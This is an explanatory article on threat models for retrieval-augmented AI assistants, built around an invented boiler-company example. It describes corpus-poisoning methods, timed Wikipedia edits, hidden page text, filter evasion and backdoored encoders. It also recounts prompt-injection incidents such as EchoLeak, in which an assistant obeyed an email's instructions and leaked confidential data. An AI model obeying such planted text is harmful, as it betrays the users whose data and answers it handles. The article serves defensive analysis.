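# Who can know and change what in a retrieval-augmented system: threat models for deployments with public encoders

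## What are the parts of a retrieval-augmented system, and who controls each?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of building question-answering systems around a large language model. Before the model answers, the system searches a collection of documents, the corpus, for passages that resemble the question and copies the best matches into the model's prompt. A language model on its own has only what it learned in training. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *DenialRAG* that with RAG the corpus can change while the model stays the same, which suits facts, policies and records that go out of date quickly. Customer-support assistants, internal company assistants and search engines all use the method.

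Anyone whose text reaches the corpus also gains some influence over the answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's central problem as an attacker's ability to steer the answer without touching the model or the prompt that the user sees. The extent of this influence depends on which parts of the system the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows about the rest.

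The running example is an invented company that sells and repairs domestic boilers and runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant draws on a wiki edited by the company's staff, manuals supplied by the boiler manufacturers, and a public forum where customers swap advice. The company is the operator of the system (some papers write "deployer"). It compares questions with documents using an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and it has picked one that anyone can download. This is a common choice. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) reports more than 300 million downloads of one such encoder, MiniLM-L6, by February 2025.

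### From a forum post to an answer

Suppose a forum member writes a long post about replacing the pressure valve on a boiler. The first four steps happen before anyone asks a question.

1. The company's crawler, a program that collects web pages, copies the post into the corpus.
2. A second program strips out the page layout and splits the text into chunks, perhaps one for each paragraph.
3. The encoder turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length that represents the chunk's meaning.
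4. The system stores the vectors, with the text they came from, in an index. The index usually sits in a database built for vectors.

Some weeks later a customer asks the assistant how often the valve needs replacing.

5. The same encoder turns the question into a vector.
6. The retriever compares that vector with the stored ones and returns the k closest passages, known as the top-k. Some systems then run a second model, a reranker, over these candidates.
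7. The system joins three pieces of text into one prompt: the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions, then the retrieved passages, then the customer's question.
8. The language model writes an answer from that prompt.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) also lists eight steps, but begins with the question. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) describes a small working system with much the same structure. It used the public encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces vectors of 384 numbers, and passed the top three passages to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model small enough to run on a machine with 8 GB of memory.

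Zhurekbay and colleagues write the whole process as one formula:

a = G(q, R_k(q, K))

Here q is the user's question, K is the corpus, and R is the retriever. R_k(q, K) is the set of k passages from K that R ranks highest for q. G is the generator, a language model, and a is its answer. The formula leaves out the system prompt, which G also receives, and does not show the encoder, which is part of R. The company chooses R, G and k. Customers supply q, and other people write part of K, which changes whenever they write more.

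### How the retriever ranks passages

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For a question q and a passage d with vectors e_q and e_d, it is

sim(q, d) = (e_q · e_d) / (‖e_q‖ ‖e_d‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

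Vectors with two numbers are enough to show the ranking. Let the customer's question have the vector (4, 3), whose length is 5.

| Passage | Source | Vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post on replacing the valve | Public forum | (3, 4) | 5 | 24 | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Service schedule for the valve | Supplier manual | (24, 7) | 25 | 117 | 117 / (5 × 25) = 0.94 |
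| Refund rules | Staff wiki | (0, 2) | 2 | 6 | 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.60 |

With k = 2, the forum post and the service schedule go into the prompt and the refund rules stay out. Ranked by dot product alone, without the division by length, the manual would have come first only because its vector is longer. Fasolino's system scales every vector to length 1 before storing it, so the dot product and the cosine are equal.

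The retriever ranks passages by similarity alone and does not use the "Source" column, so a high rank does not mean that the source is trusted. The forum post outranks the manufacturer's own schedule because its vector is slightly nearer to the question's. If the boiler company wants manuals to outrank forum posts, it has to record where each passage came from and write a rule that uses the record. A high rank also does not guarantee that the whole passage is relevant. In the experiments of *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), an attacker inserts arbitrary sentences into a passage that already ranks well for some question, and the altered passage can still rank highly for it.

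The language model is poorly placed to make up for this. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) notes that the prompt-assembly step treats all retrieved text alike. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the use of a single channel for instructions and data. A retrieved passage can therefore carry a false claim or a command that the model may obey. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that systems often treat retrieved text as evidence even when it is stale or hostile.

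One of Fasolino's control experiments suggests how strongly the passages can affect a model's answers. The questions concerned well-known facts, and with no passages the model answered correctly in 83.7% of 147 runs. When it was given three true passages on unrelated subjects and told to answer only from the context or else reply that it had too little information, it declined to answer every time. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the runs without passages needed a different instruction, and it covers one small model and 37 distinct questions. But many operators will want a support assistant to answer only from the context, and a model that does so no longer uses its own knowledge as a check.

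### The parties

Five parties matter in the boiler company's system.

- The operator chooses the encoder, the language model and the sources, writes the system prompt and runs the crawler. It does not write most of the text that the assistant reads.
- Outside contributors write that text. Forum members control their own posts, and manufacturers control their manuals. Employees who edit the wiki belong here too if they have no part in running the assistant: Zhurekbay and colleagues list internal contributors among the upstream sources that a deployer does not fully control.
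- Users control the questions they type and see the answers. The same person may also post on the forum.
- The host of the vector store runs the database that holds the index. A company can do this itself or rent the service, and if it rents, another firm's staff and software handle its vectors.
- The adversary is whoever wants the assistant to misbehave. This party has no fixed place in the system. It may be a forum member, a user, a dishonest employee, or an intruder in the host's network, and what it controls follows from the place it occupies.

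Researchers differ on which of these places an adversary may take. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of systems that take in documents continuously, the adversary either submits content or controls a source that the operator has already approved. This includes a supplier's hijacked account but not a malicious operator, which the paper excludes. Arzanipour and colleagues allow for insiders by defining a white-box adversary, who can see some or all of the retriever's weights, the document vectors and the generator's parameters. *TrustRAG* (2026), a design that keeps records of documents on blockchains, goes further and does not assume that the RAG service itself is fully trustworthy, so it binds the service with cryptographic commitments and a fixed rule for replaying the ranking. Most customers of a boiler company would have no use for these checks, which would make more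 sense where several organisations pool their documents and none of them wants to rely on the one that runs the search.

### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a party the system does not trust to a component that treats the data as trusted. The term comes from general software security. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises designers to mark these boundaries on a system diagram, since the system may have to validate or block the data that crosses them.

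Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, identify two essential boundaries in a RAG system. Documents cross the first when the operator acquires them, and an attacker's document may then remain in storage. Retrieved passages cross the second when they enter the prompt. Nouyep and colleagues divide what many descriptions of RAG treat as a single "indexing" stage into acquisition, preprocessing and vector indexing, because only acquisition touches the outside world. The other two stages offer an attacker no direct way in, although a document that got past acquisition can still do harm there.

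MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, helps explain why the second boundary causes trouble. It defines a trust boundary violation as mixing trusted and untrusted data in one data structure or message. In its example, a web program copies a username from a request into the session record before checking that the user has logged in, so programmers who later read the record can easily assume the name was verified. The entry does not discuss language models, but a RAG prompt fits the definition closely because it deliberately combines the company's instructions and a stranger's forum post in a single text. The operator can label the passages as untrusted, but the label is also just text in that message.

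Most published attacks begin at the first boundary. Xu and colleagues sorted 64 papers on attacks by the point where the attacker first acts. The attacker plants content before retrieval in 42 papers, interferes with retrieval itself in five, works through passages already retrieved in one, and tries to extract private documents in 16. Of the 56 papers on defences in the same survey, only four focus mainly on the corpus and its intake.

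### Threat models, and how one paper assigns control

A threat model states what kind of attacker a system or a defence should withstand. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a security claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could alter the model's weights. The limits on the attacker therefore matter as much as the attacker's powers. If a defence is claimed to withstand one malicious document, an attack with fifty documents is useful research but does not refute the claim.

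Vassilev and colleagues provide terms for the first and last of these parts. An attacker's goal may be to disrupt the service, corrupt its output, obtain private information, or get around the owner's restrictions on its use. Capabilities include query access, which every customer of the boiler company has, and resource control, which is the power to change documents that the model will read while it is running. Forum members have resource control over their own posts. Only a quite different attacker could control the training data or the model itself.

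*DenialRAG*, by Zhurekbay and colleagues, shows how these parts fit together. It describes an attack in which one planted document names the correct answer to a question, denies it and argues for a wrong one. The paper identifies three actors.

| Actor | Controls | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The retriever, the generator and the system prompt | Full control over what enters the corpus |
| Adversary | One inserted document of at most 100 words | Any other access to the system, including the ability to ask it questions |
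| Defender | The same components as the deployer, and any defence that acts on the question, the passages, the prompt or the answer | Control over all upstream writes; knowledge of which passage, if any, is malicious |

The adversary wants the system to give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. It knows the question and the correct answer, but not the retriever's parameters, the other documents or the defence in use. The threat model excludes attacks on availability and confidentiality, attacks that use several documents, attacks that need a trigger phrase in the user's question, and any direct compromise of the retriever or the generator. An attack succeeds if the system's reply contains the wrong answer word for word. This test is easy to apply, but it would also count a reply that mentioned the wrong answer only to reject it.

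The deployer and the defender control the same components, and in the boiler company they would probably be the same team. Treating them as separate roles lets Zhurekbay and colleagues describe the system first without protection and then with it. All five defences they test act when a question is asked, after the malicious document has entered the corpus, which is consistent with a defender who cannot vet every upstream write.

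Their adversary is "black-box", a term whose meaning varies between papers. Arzanipour and colleagues also use it for an adversary without access to the model's internals, but their adversary can query the system and study the answers. The black-box attacker in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) knows the target question and can write to the corpus, but doesn't know the retriever's architecture or weights. If the encoder is public, that last assumption may underestimate what the attacker knows.

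In the support assistant example, the adversary of *DenialRAG* is a forum member who can get one short post into the corpus and never uses the chat. The victim is the customer who asks about the valve. The table has no entry for the customer or the host of the vector store. Because the host is left out, the boiler company can get some idea of the risk from its forum from the paper's attack success rates, but not of the risk from a rented database.

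## How does outside text enter the corpus, and what can the operator check on arrival?

The boiler company controls its intake software, which consists of the crawler, the program that strips out page layout, the list of sites to visit and the timetable. It does not control what people write on those sites. An attacker who took over the crawler could add any number of documents and skip every check. Most published attacks assume only that the attacker can write to a source the crawler already reads. Such an attacker has no access to the software but may still be able to predict what it will do, for example when it will next copy a page.

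### The entry points

The company's assistant could take in text through six kinds of channel.

| Entry point | Who can write | Who reads the text first | What an attacker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled public pages, such as the customer forum | Anyone with a forum account or a website | Volunteer moderators, or nobody | Publish something where the crawler will find it |
| Editable encyclopedias | Almost anyone | Other editors, usually after the edit has gone live | Make an edit that lasts until the operator's copy |
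| Uploads and support tickets | Any customer | The employee who answers the ticket | Submit text that the company later adds to the corpus |
| Email and shared folders | Anyone who knows an address, or who has access to the folder | Spam and malware filters | Send a message, or get somebody to save a file |
| Third-party feeds, such as manufacturers' manuals | The supplier's staff | The supplier | Take over a supplier's account or web address |
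| The staff wiki | Employees | Colleagues, if they happen to look | Be an employee, or steal an employee's login |

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a few planted texts lead the system to give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. Many later papers use this attack as a baseline. The paper names several routes into the corpus: malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news and purpose-built websites, and insiders who write to a company's private collection.

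The people and filters in the third column mostly serve other purposes. A support agent reads a ticket to solve the customer's problem, and a spam filter screens for advertising and malware. Neither checks whether a statement about a pressure valve is safe to repeat to the next customer. Tickets carry a further risk if the company adds resolved ones to the corpus for their answers, because the customer's own account of the fault is added along with the employee's reply unless the software separates them.

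Web addresses can also change hands. If a boiler manufacturer goes out of business and stops paying for its domain, anyone can buy the name and publish new "manuals" at the old address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimated the price of such takeovers for collections of image links that developers use to train models. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year or less was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images in each collection. On the day one of them, COYO-700M, came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000. The paper's search of two of the collections found no signs that anyone had carried out such a takeover.

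### The Wikipedia estimate

To show that an attacker can realistically get text into a corpus, Zou and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents can be maliciously edited. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* derived this figure from edits made between January 2021 and June 2022. Almost anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so the citation is misleading about what was measured. The figure estimates the share of articles in which a malicious edit would still be present when somebody copies the page.

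Dataset builders normally work from the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes, which for the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. If an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program reaches it, the false text stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts the page minutes later. The attacker therefore needs to know when the program will arrive. It works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so the previous snapshot gives a good prediction:

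t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_0 is the time the new snapshot starts, t_i is the time the program copies article i, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous snapshot. If the program copied an article five hours after the start last time, it will probably copy that article about five hours after the start this time. Most predictions were right to within roughly 30 minutes.

The researchers then estimated the share of malicious edits that would end up in the snapshot if the attacker made each one a minutes after the predicted time (a can be negative):

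A(a) = (1/|D|) Σ_i [1 − p_rev(i)] × [1 − late(i)]

D is the set of articles. The term late(i) is 1 if the edit comes after the earliest time the program might have copied the article, and 0 otherwise. The term p_rev(i) is the probability that an editor undoes the edit before the latest such time. An article adds nothing to the sum if late(i) is 1. If the edit is in time and has to last 30 minutes, the article adds about 0.35, because roughly 35% of the reversions in the data took longer than that. The best choice of a gives an average of 0.065.

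The 6.5% is best understood as the chance that a single well-timed edit to an arbitrary article reaches the English snapshot. The estimate is cautious in that it takes the unfavourable end of each time window and allows one attempt per article. But the researchers picked the best value of a in hindsight, and they expect edit limits and IP address blocks to stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia. They made no edits themselves, and their reversion times come only from edits that somebody noticed and undid. A plausible false sentence might last much longer. The same analysis of 35 other languages gave rates between 0.95% and 25.3%, and 22 of those languages were easier to poison than English.

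The attack in *PoisonedRAG* needs only a few short texts for each question, so an attacker's chance of reaching one particular page matters more than the share of the encyclopedia they could reach. A determined attacker can also try again at the next snapshot. A RAG operator who loads a snapshot will keep any false text in it until a newer snapshot replaces it. The estimate does not apply to other sources, so the boiler company cannot use it to predict how long a false post would last on its forum.

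### Files on a computer and messages in an inbox

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that search the files on a user's own computer. The attacker has to get one file onto the disk, and the paper suggests spam, targeted phishing or a download that a malicious website starts automatically. The attacker does not control the file system or know what else is on it. One part of the planted text is designed to make the retriever select it only when the user's question contains a chosen word, such as a brand name. Another part contains instructions for the language model. In the main tests, the retriever returned the top five passages from a collection of more than eight million, and the planted text was not among them for at most 10.7% of the questions that contained the word. Each of the six brand and celebrity names had 25 test questions.

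The researchers then tried the method on ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that runs RAG on a personal computer. They did not know which retriever it used and prepared their text using a different one. With NVIDIA's own sample collection of gaming articles and the trigger word "Xbox", the planted document ranked first and the assistant gave a hostile opinion of the product. With a collection of emails from the energy company Enron and the trigger word "credit", the assistant printed everything it had retrieved, including emails. The researchers reported no success rate for these individual demonstrations, and they placed the file in the collection themselves. The results are good evidence of what one file can do once it has arrived, but not of how often phishing would deliver it.

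Outside text has entered commercial assistants through email. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which deployed a fix in May. Both companies disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker had no account at the target company and could not query Copilot, and could only send an employee an email.

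The email contained no malware and read like an ordinary business request to a colleague, so it got past Microsoft's classifier for hidden instructions. The attack began when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

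*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. It also describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions could make the tool look up sensitive data in the inbox and send it to an outside address. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

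*Trust No AI* (2024) records an earlier flaw in the same Microsoft product as EchoLeak, found in February 2024 and fixed that July. That attack also began with an email but needed the victim to follow a link, so Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind is true only of attacks that need no click. Microsoft knew of no customers attacked through EchoLeak, and ShadowLeak came to light through research rather than through victims. These cases show that a stranger needed only an email address to get text into the prompt of a widely used assistant. They all involved stealing data, so they are weaker evidence about planted falsehoods, which leave no suspicious network request and which a victim could easily mistake for an ordinary model error.

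### What parsing and chunking do to an inserted text

The operator's software changes the text before indexing it, starting with parsing, which can pick up words that no human visitor sees. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a homepage for an invented academic and added text to its source code that browsers do not display. A RAG system could answer 40 questions about the academic after scraping the original page, but only two of them after scraping the altered one. Hu and colleagues present this as a way for website owners to spoil their content for unauthorised scrapers, but a malicious author could use the same trick. A moderator who views the page in a browser will miss this hidden text, but a parser that keeps only what a browser would show should remove it.

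Chunking can hinder the attacker. A text in the style of *PoisonedRAG* has two parts, one that resembles the target question so that the retriever finds the text, and one that supports the wrong answer. If the software splits the document between the two parts, the retriever may return the first without the second.

How often the software splits a planted text depends on the lengths involved. Suppose it cuts a long page every 128 tokens (words or parts of words), with no overlap between chunks. A planted text of 40 tokens fits into a single chunk from 89 of the 128 starting positions, so the software will split it about 30% of the time. A text of more than 128 tokens will never fit. Researchers tested many published attacks on very short documents, which avoided the problem. Chaudhari and colleagues keep their planted text shorter than a passage so that the retriever returns all of it at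 once.

Hu and colleagues instead train for the cut. They fine-tune a small language model to write planted texts, and during training each candidate text p receives a score for the target question q and the wrong answer α:

R(p; q, α) = R_ret + R_gen + R_lex + R_ppl

- R_ret measures how well p matches the question, both in shared words and in average cosine similarity under three public encoders.
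- R_gen is 1 if a stand-in language model gives the wrong answer after reading p, and 0 if it does not.
- R_lex repeats those two measurements with reworded versions of the question.
- R_ppl rewards fluent text.

To imitate chunking, the training program cuts p at a random point, scores the front and the rear separately, and keeps the higher score:

max(R(p_front; q, α), R(p_rear; q, α))

This favours texts that leave at least one working piece wherever they are cut. The paper's example states the wrong answer three times in 20 words.

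In the main test, the system split the Harry Potter books into 128-token chunks and passed the top three to Llama 3 8B to answer questions about the books. With one planted text per question, Confundo produced the attacker's answer for 88% of the questions, compared with 54% for the next-best attack, AuthChain. Without training for the intake pipeline, Confundo's rate fell to 59%, or 62% with a different language model, so that training accounts for much of the gap. Length probably explains some of the rest, because Confundo's texts averaged 31 words while AuthChain's averaged 115, which is roughly 143 tokens and too long for one chunk.

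The threat model assumes that this attacker knows nothing about the system, but the main test used one of the three encoders that the researchers had trained on. The 88% figure is therefore somewhat favourable, although Hu and colleagues also report almost perfect retrieval with retrievers they had not trained on. Changing the chunk size seems to be a weak defence. Some rival attacks did better with larger chunks, which cut their texts less often. Confundo did slightly worse with larger chunks, because more ordinary text surrounded its short message, but it stayed ahead at every size tested.

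### Checks on arrival

In literature up to 30 April 2026, Xu and colleagues found 42 attacks that start before retrieval but only four defences at that stage. Two of the defences deal with admission or provenance (the record of where a text came from). One decentralises provenance and access control, and the other attaches cryptographic proof of origin to the evidence behind an answer. The remaining two trace a harmful answer back to the responsible passage, which helps with cleanup. The survey assigns each paper to a single stage, and experts chose most of its 135 papers from 552 eligible ones. A different selection would give different numbers, though only a very different one would close the gap between attacks and defences.

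As a test of the available checks, suppose a forum member of five years posts that the pressure valve needs replacing every ten years, when the manufacturer says every five. The post is well written, and the member may believe it.

Authentication ties each document to an account, so the company can later find and remove everything that account wrote. It doesn't stop the valve post, whose author is who they claim to be. A dishonest employee or an intruder with a supplier's password can also pass the check, and one person can register several forum accounts. Email is even harder to restrict because companies need to receive messages from strangers.

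An allow-list limits the crawler to sites the operator has approved. The forum is on the boiler company's list because the company wants its contents, and Wikipedia would be on many others. Approval covers whatever appears at the address, including anything the new owner of a lapsed domain puts there. EchoLeak exploited a similar weakness to send data out. The software loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch any other address on request.

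**Provenance labels.** The company can record the source, author, date and reviewer of every document. The chunking program must copy this label to each chunk, and a single label for a whole page is too coarse for a forum thread or a wiki article with many authors. The valve post would be correctly labeled "public forum", which would not keep it out but would let the company rank manuals above forum posts or show customers where an answer came from. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking external text in the prompt and telling the model not to obey commands inside it, along with access rules that depend on a text's origin. Such a mark might have helped against EchoLeak, where the email contained a command, but the valve post contains none.

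Digital signatures would make labels harder to forge. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that somebody has to issue the keys, and that it is unclear who could play this part for RAG systems. They also expect strict admission rules to shrink the knowledge base and make it less useful. A few boiler manufacturers could probably be persuaded to sign their manuals, but thousands of forum members could not. (Signatures over the stored vectors are a separate measure, aimed at changes after admission.)

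The operator can store a cryptographic hash of each approved document, a short fingerprint that changes if the document changes at all, and reject later versions that do not match. This works for manuals, which rarely change, but rejects too much on the open web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* compared a set of 3.3 million images downloaded in 2018 with what the same addresses held in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, and many of the others had presumably just changed size or format.

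The same paper suggests a waiting period for editable sources. On English Wikipedia, extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. The boiler company could easily do the same by keeping new forum posts out of the index for a day while moderators review them. But the percentages cover only edits that someone eventually reverted. If no reader of the forum knows the manufacturer's schedule, the valve post will still be there however long the company waits.

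The operator can screen incoming text with automatic filters that look for abnormal writing, often by measuring perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. *TriShieldRAG* cites a test of such a filter by Zou and colleagues on their own planted texts. The filter's AUC, the probability that it rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random genuine one, was 0.25 on one dataset and 0.12 on another. Guessing would score 0.5. The filter did worse than guessing because a language model had written the planted texts, and they read more smoothly than the genuine ones. Removing exact duplicates did not help either, since the model had written each planted text separately. Confundo's planted texts also have low perplexity, at 13 against 23 for the Harry Potter dataset as a whole.

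*TriShieldRAG* includes an "Ingest Guard" that screens documents on arrival using their wording and statistical features. Against the published texts of *PoisonedRAG*, the guard and two later stages together cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew about the guard. They kept the false claims and changed only the formatting, and the guard missed all 500 planted documents. With the guard bypassed, the full system did no better than an unprotected one on the same questions (62% attack success against 56%). This result deserves more weight than the 1%, because the operator cannot count on attackers to keep using a format that the guard recognises.

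A heating engineer on the company's staff would spot the error about the valve at once. Of the checks described so far, only human review would reliably catch it, but someone has to read every post, and the company set up the crawler partly to avoid that work. It might make sense to reserve expert review for topics where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as gas and pressure.

Reddy and Gujral map each step of EchoLeak to two widely used references, the list of top risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, and SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. They classify the email's arrival as prompt injection under OWASP's 2023 list, and prompt injection ranks first in both that list and the 2025 one. The matching NIST controls are input validation, spam protection and system monitoring. For Copilot's retrieval of the email into an internal query,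 Reddy and Gujral name least privilege, the rule that a component should have no more access than its task requires.

These controls work better against hidden commands than against false statements. Input validation works well for a date or a postcode, which has a set format, but Reddy and Gujral themselves say that free text does not allow such strict checks. Least privilege would limit what a hijacked assistant can leak, but it does not help with the valve post, which involves no request for access and has no format errors for validation to catch.

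The company could also compare new text with a source it trusts more. A program could extract the ten-year interval from the forum post, find the five-year interval in the manual and hold the post for an engineer. Some filters make similar comparisons later, among the passages retrieved for a question. At intake, the method needs a trusted document on the same subject, but the company crawls the forum largely for questions that its manuals do not answer.

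## What does an attacker know when the encoder is public?

Once the valve post is in the index, its rank depends largely on the encoder, and the boiler company uses a public one. Many researchers would call a forum member who has downloaded it a "white-box" attacker with respect to the retriever, but the term has several meanings. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) define it in *Retrieved But Not Reliable* as unrestricted access to the model's parameters, architecture, source code and other internal details. Zou and colleagues mean only that the attacker can access the retriever's parameters, while Arzanipour and colleagues also count the stored document vectors among the internals. The download includes the encoder's parameters but not the company's stored vectors.

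### Five kinds of knowledge

| Kind of knowledge | What it means for the boiler company | Does a public encoder give it away? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The type and number of the encoder's layers, and the length of its vectors | Yes |
| Weights (parameters) | The numbers the encoder learned in training | Yes, unless the company has trained it further |
| Identity | The fact that this assistant uses this encoder | No, but an attacker may guess it or find it out |
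| Configuration | Chunk length, similarity measure, the value of k, any reranker | No, but the default settings of popular software are public |
| Stored vectors | The contents of the index | No, but an attacker can compute the vector of any text they already have |

An attacker who knows the first three can test an attack on their own computer. The forum member encodes the valve question, a draft of the post and the manual, which is on the manufacturer's website, then compares each text's cosine similarity to the question. With the vectors used earlier, the post scores 0.96 and the manual 0.94, so the member learns, without using the company's system, that the draft would outrank the manual.

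The rehearsal can still go wrong if the member misjudges the configuration. If the company splits the manual at different points than the member assumed, the chunks have different vectors. If it ranks by dot product, the manual ranks higher, and a reranker could reverse the order again. Some of these settings are easy to guess. OpenWebUI, a popular program for running an assistant over one's own documents, splits text by default into chunks of 1,000 characters that overlap by 100. Some encoders also need a fixed label in front of each question or passage, which their developers publish.

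The stored vectors are a separate matter, because a copy of the encoder does not open the company's database. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, the attacker has the encoder's weights but cannot read the corpus. The forum member could recompute vectors for the forum and the manuals, which are public, but not for the staff wiki. (If the stored vectors leak, a public encoder may help someone recover the text behind them.)

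The company could also fine-tune the encoder by training it further on its own support questions. The architecture and original weights would stay public, but the final weights would be private. Whether they stay private depends on what else the company exposes. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes training imitations of commercial encoders on the vectors their APIs returned, without knowing how the providers had built or trained the originals. It also describes earlier thefts of encoders fine-tuned from well-known public models. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), the attacker cannot query the encoder and works from a leaked set of texts paired with their vectors. The attacker adds a small trainable component after a public encoder and adjusts only that component until its output resembles the leaked vectors.

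Neither method would work on a support assistant that returns only written answers and whose index has not leaked. Fine-tuning the encoder would therefore hide its exact weights from a forum member, but the member could still use the original public version as a stand-in for the deployed one, called a surrogate encoder.

### Degrees of access to the encoder

Threat models place the attacker at quite different distances from the encoder. From the least access to the most:

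- The attacker has no access. Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker can neither read the retriever's parameters nor send it queries. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker uses neither the retriever's parameters nor the identity of its encoder. Listing these separately is more exact, since someone may have a copy of MiniLM without knowing that the boiler company uses it.
- The attacker has a surrogate encoder. Chaudhari and colleagues did this with ChatRTX when they prepared their text with a different retriever. Tran and colleagues call such intermediate settings "gray-box".
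- The attacker can obtain vectors from the deployed encoder. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), the attacker sends text to the encoder through its standard programming interface and receives vectors, but never sees the weights. This suits commercial encoders, which anyone can rent.
- The attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how the similarity score would respond to a change in each word. This makes the search for effective wording much more efficient than trial and error.
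- The attacker controls the encoder. In *DisarmRAG* (2025), the attacker alters an encoder so that it returns a planted instruction for certain questions, then publishes it in a public model repository as a replacement for the original. The attacker can upload new versions later to change which questions trigger it.

Tran and colleagues include the ability to modify the model directly in white-box access, which combines the last two degrees. Anyone can modify their own copy of a public encoder, but this doesn't affect the boiler company unless it installs the modified copy. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) also goes beyond reading the model. It justifies white-box access by noting that developers often use standard models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, but its attacker then crafts an altered version that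 developers might mistake for an improvement. The popularity of standard models is good evidence that attackers can read the weights, but weaker evidence that developers would install a stranger's version. A company can reduce that risk by downloading only from the original publisher.

### Why researchers assume that the attacker knows the encoder

Many systems use public encoders. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, whose default retriever, UAE-Large-V1, is available on Hugging Face. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* adds OpenWebUI and the search software Meilisearch. It reports that MiniLM-L6 had appeared more than 70,000 times in GitHub projects by February 2025, and that seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time were open, so an operator who chose a public one gave up little quality.

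An attacker who knows which encoders are popular can narrow down which ones a particular company might be using, but can't tell which one it uses. If three or four encoders account for most small deployments, a forum member who can post several times could prepare a post targeting each one.

The second reason comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Zou and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle to justify studying an attacker with strong background knowledge.

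The comparison with ciphers is imperfect, because a cipher's owner can easily replace a stolen key, while an encoder has no key. If attackers discovered which encoder the boiler company used, the company would have to encode every chunk again to switch to a new one, which the attackers could then try to identify. Secrecy is therefore a poor basis for a defence, so the principle seems sound advice here even without a key.

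The first reason is a claim about real systems, and it doesn't hold for a company with a private encoder. The second, Kerckhoffs' principle, is a rule for testing, and it applies even if most attackers know very little. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* relies on both reasons. It assumes access to the weights to measure how badly retrievers can fail, and it notes that the results also cover cases where a private encoder leaks or an attacker copies it.

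### Four types of adversary

Arzanipour and colleagues classify adversaries by their access to the models, which can be black-box or white-box, and by their prior knowledge of the data, meaning the language model's training data or the RAG system's documents.

| | No prior knowledge of the data | Some or full knowledge of the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box:** can query the system and see its answers | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
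| **White-box:** can see some or all of the models' internals | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

The Unaware Observer is the weakest attacker and the Aware Insider is the strongest. The paper does not rank the other two, because which is stronger depends on the attacker's goal. For example, an attacker checking whether a particular document is in the corpus might gain more from knowing part of the corpus than from seeing the weights.

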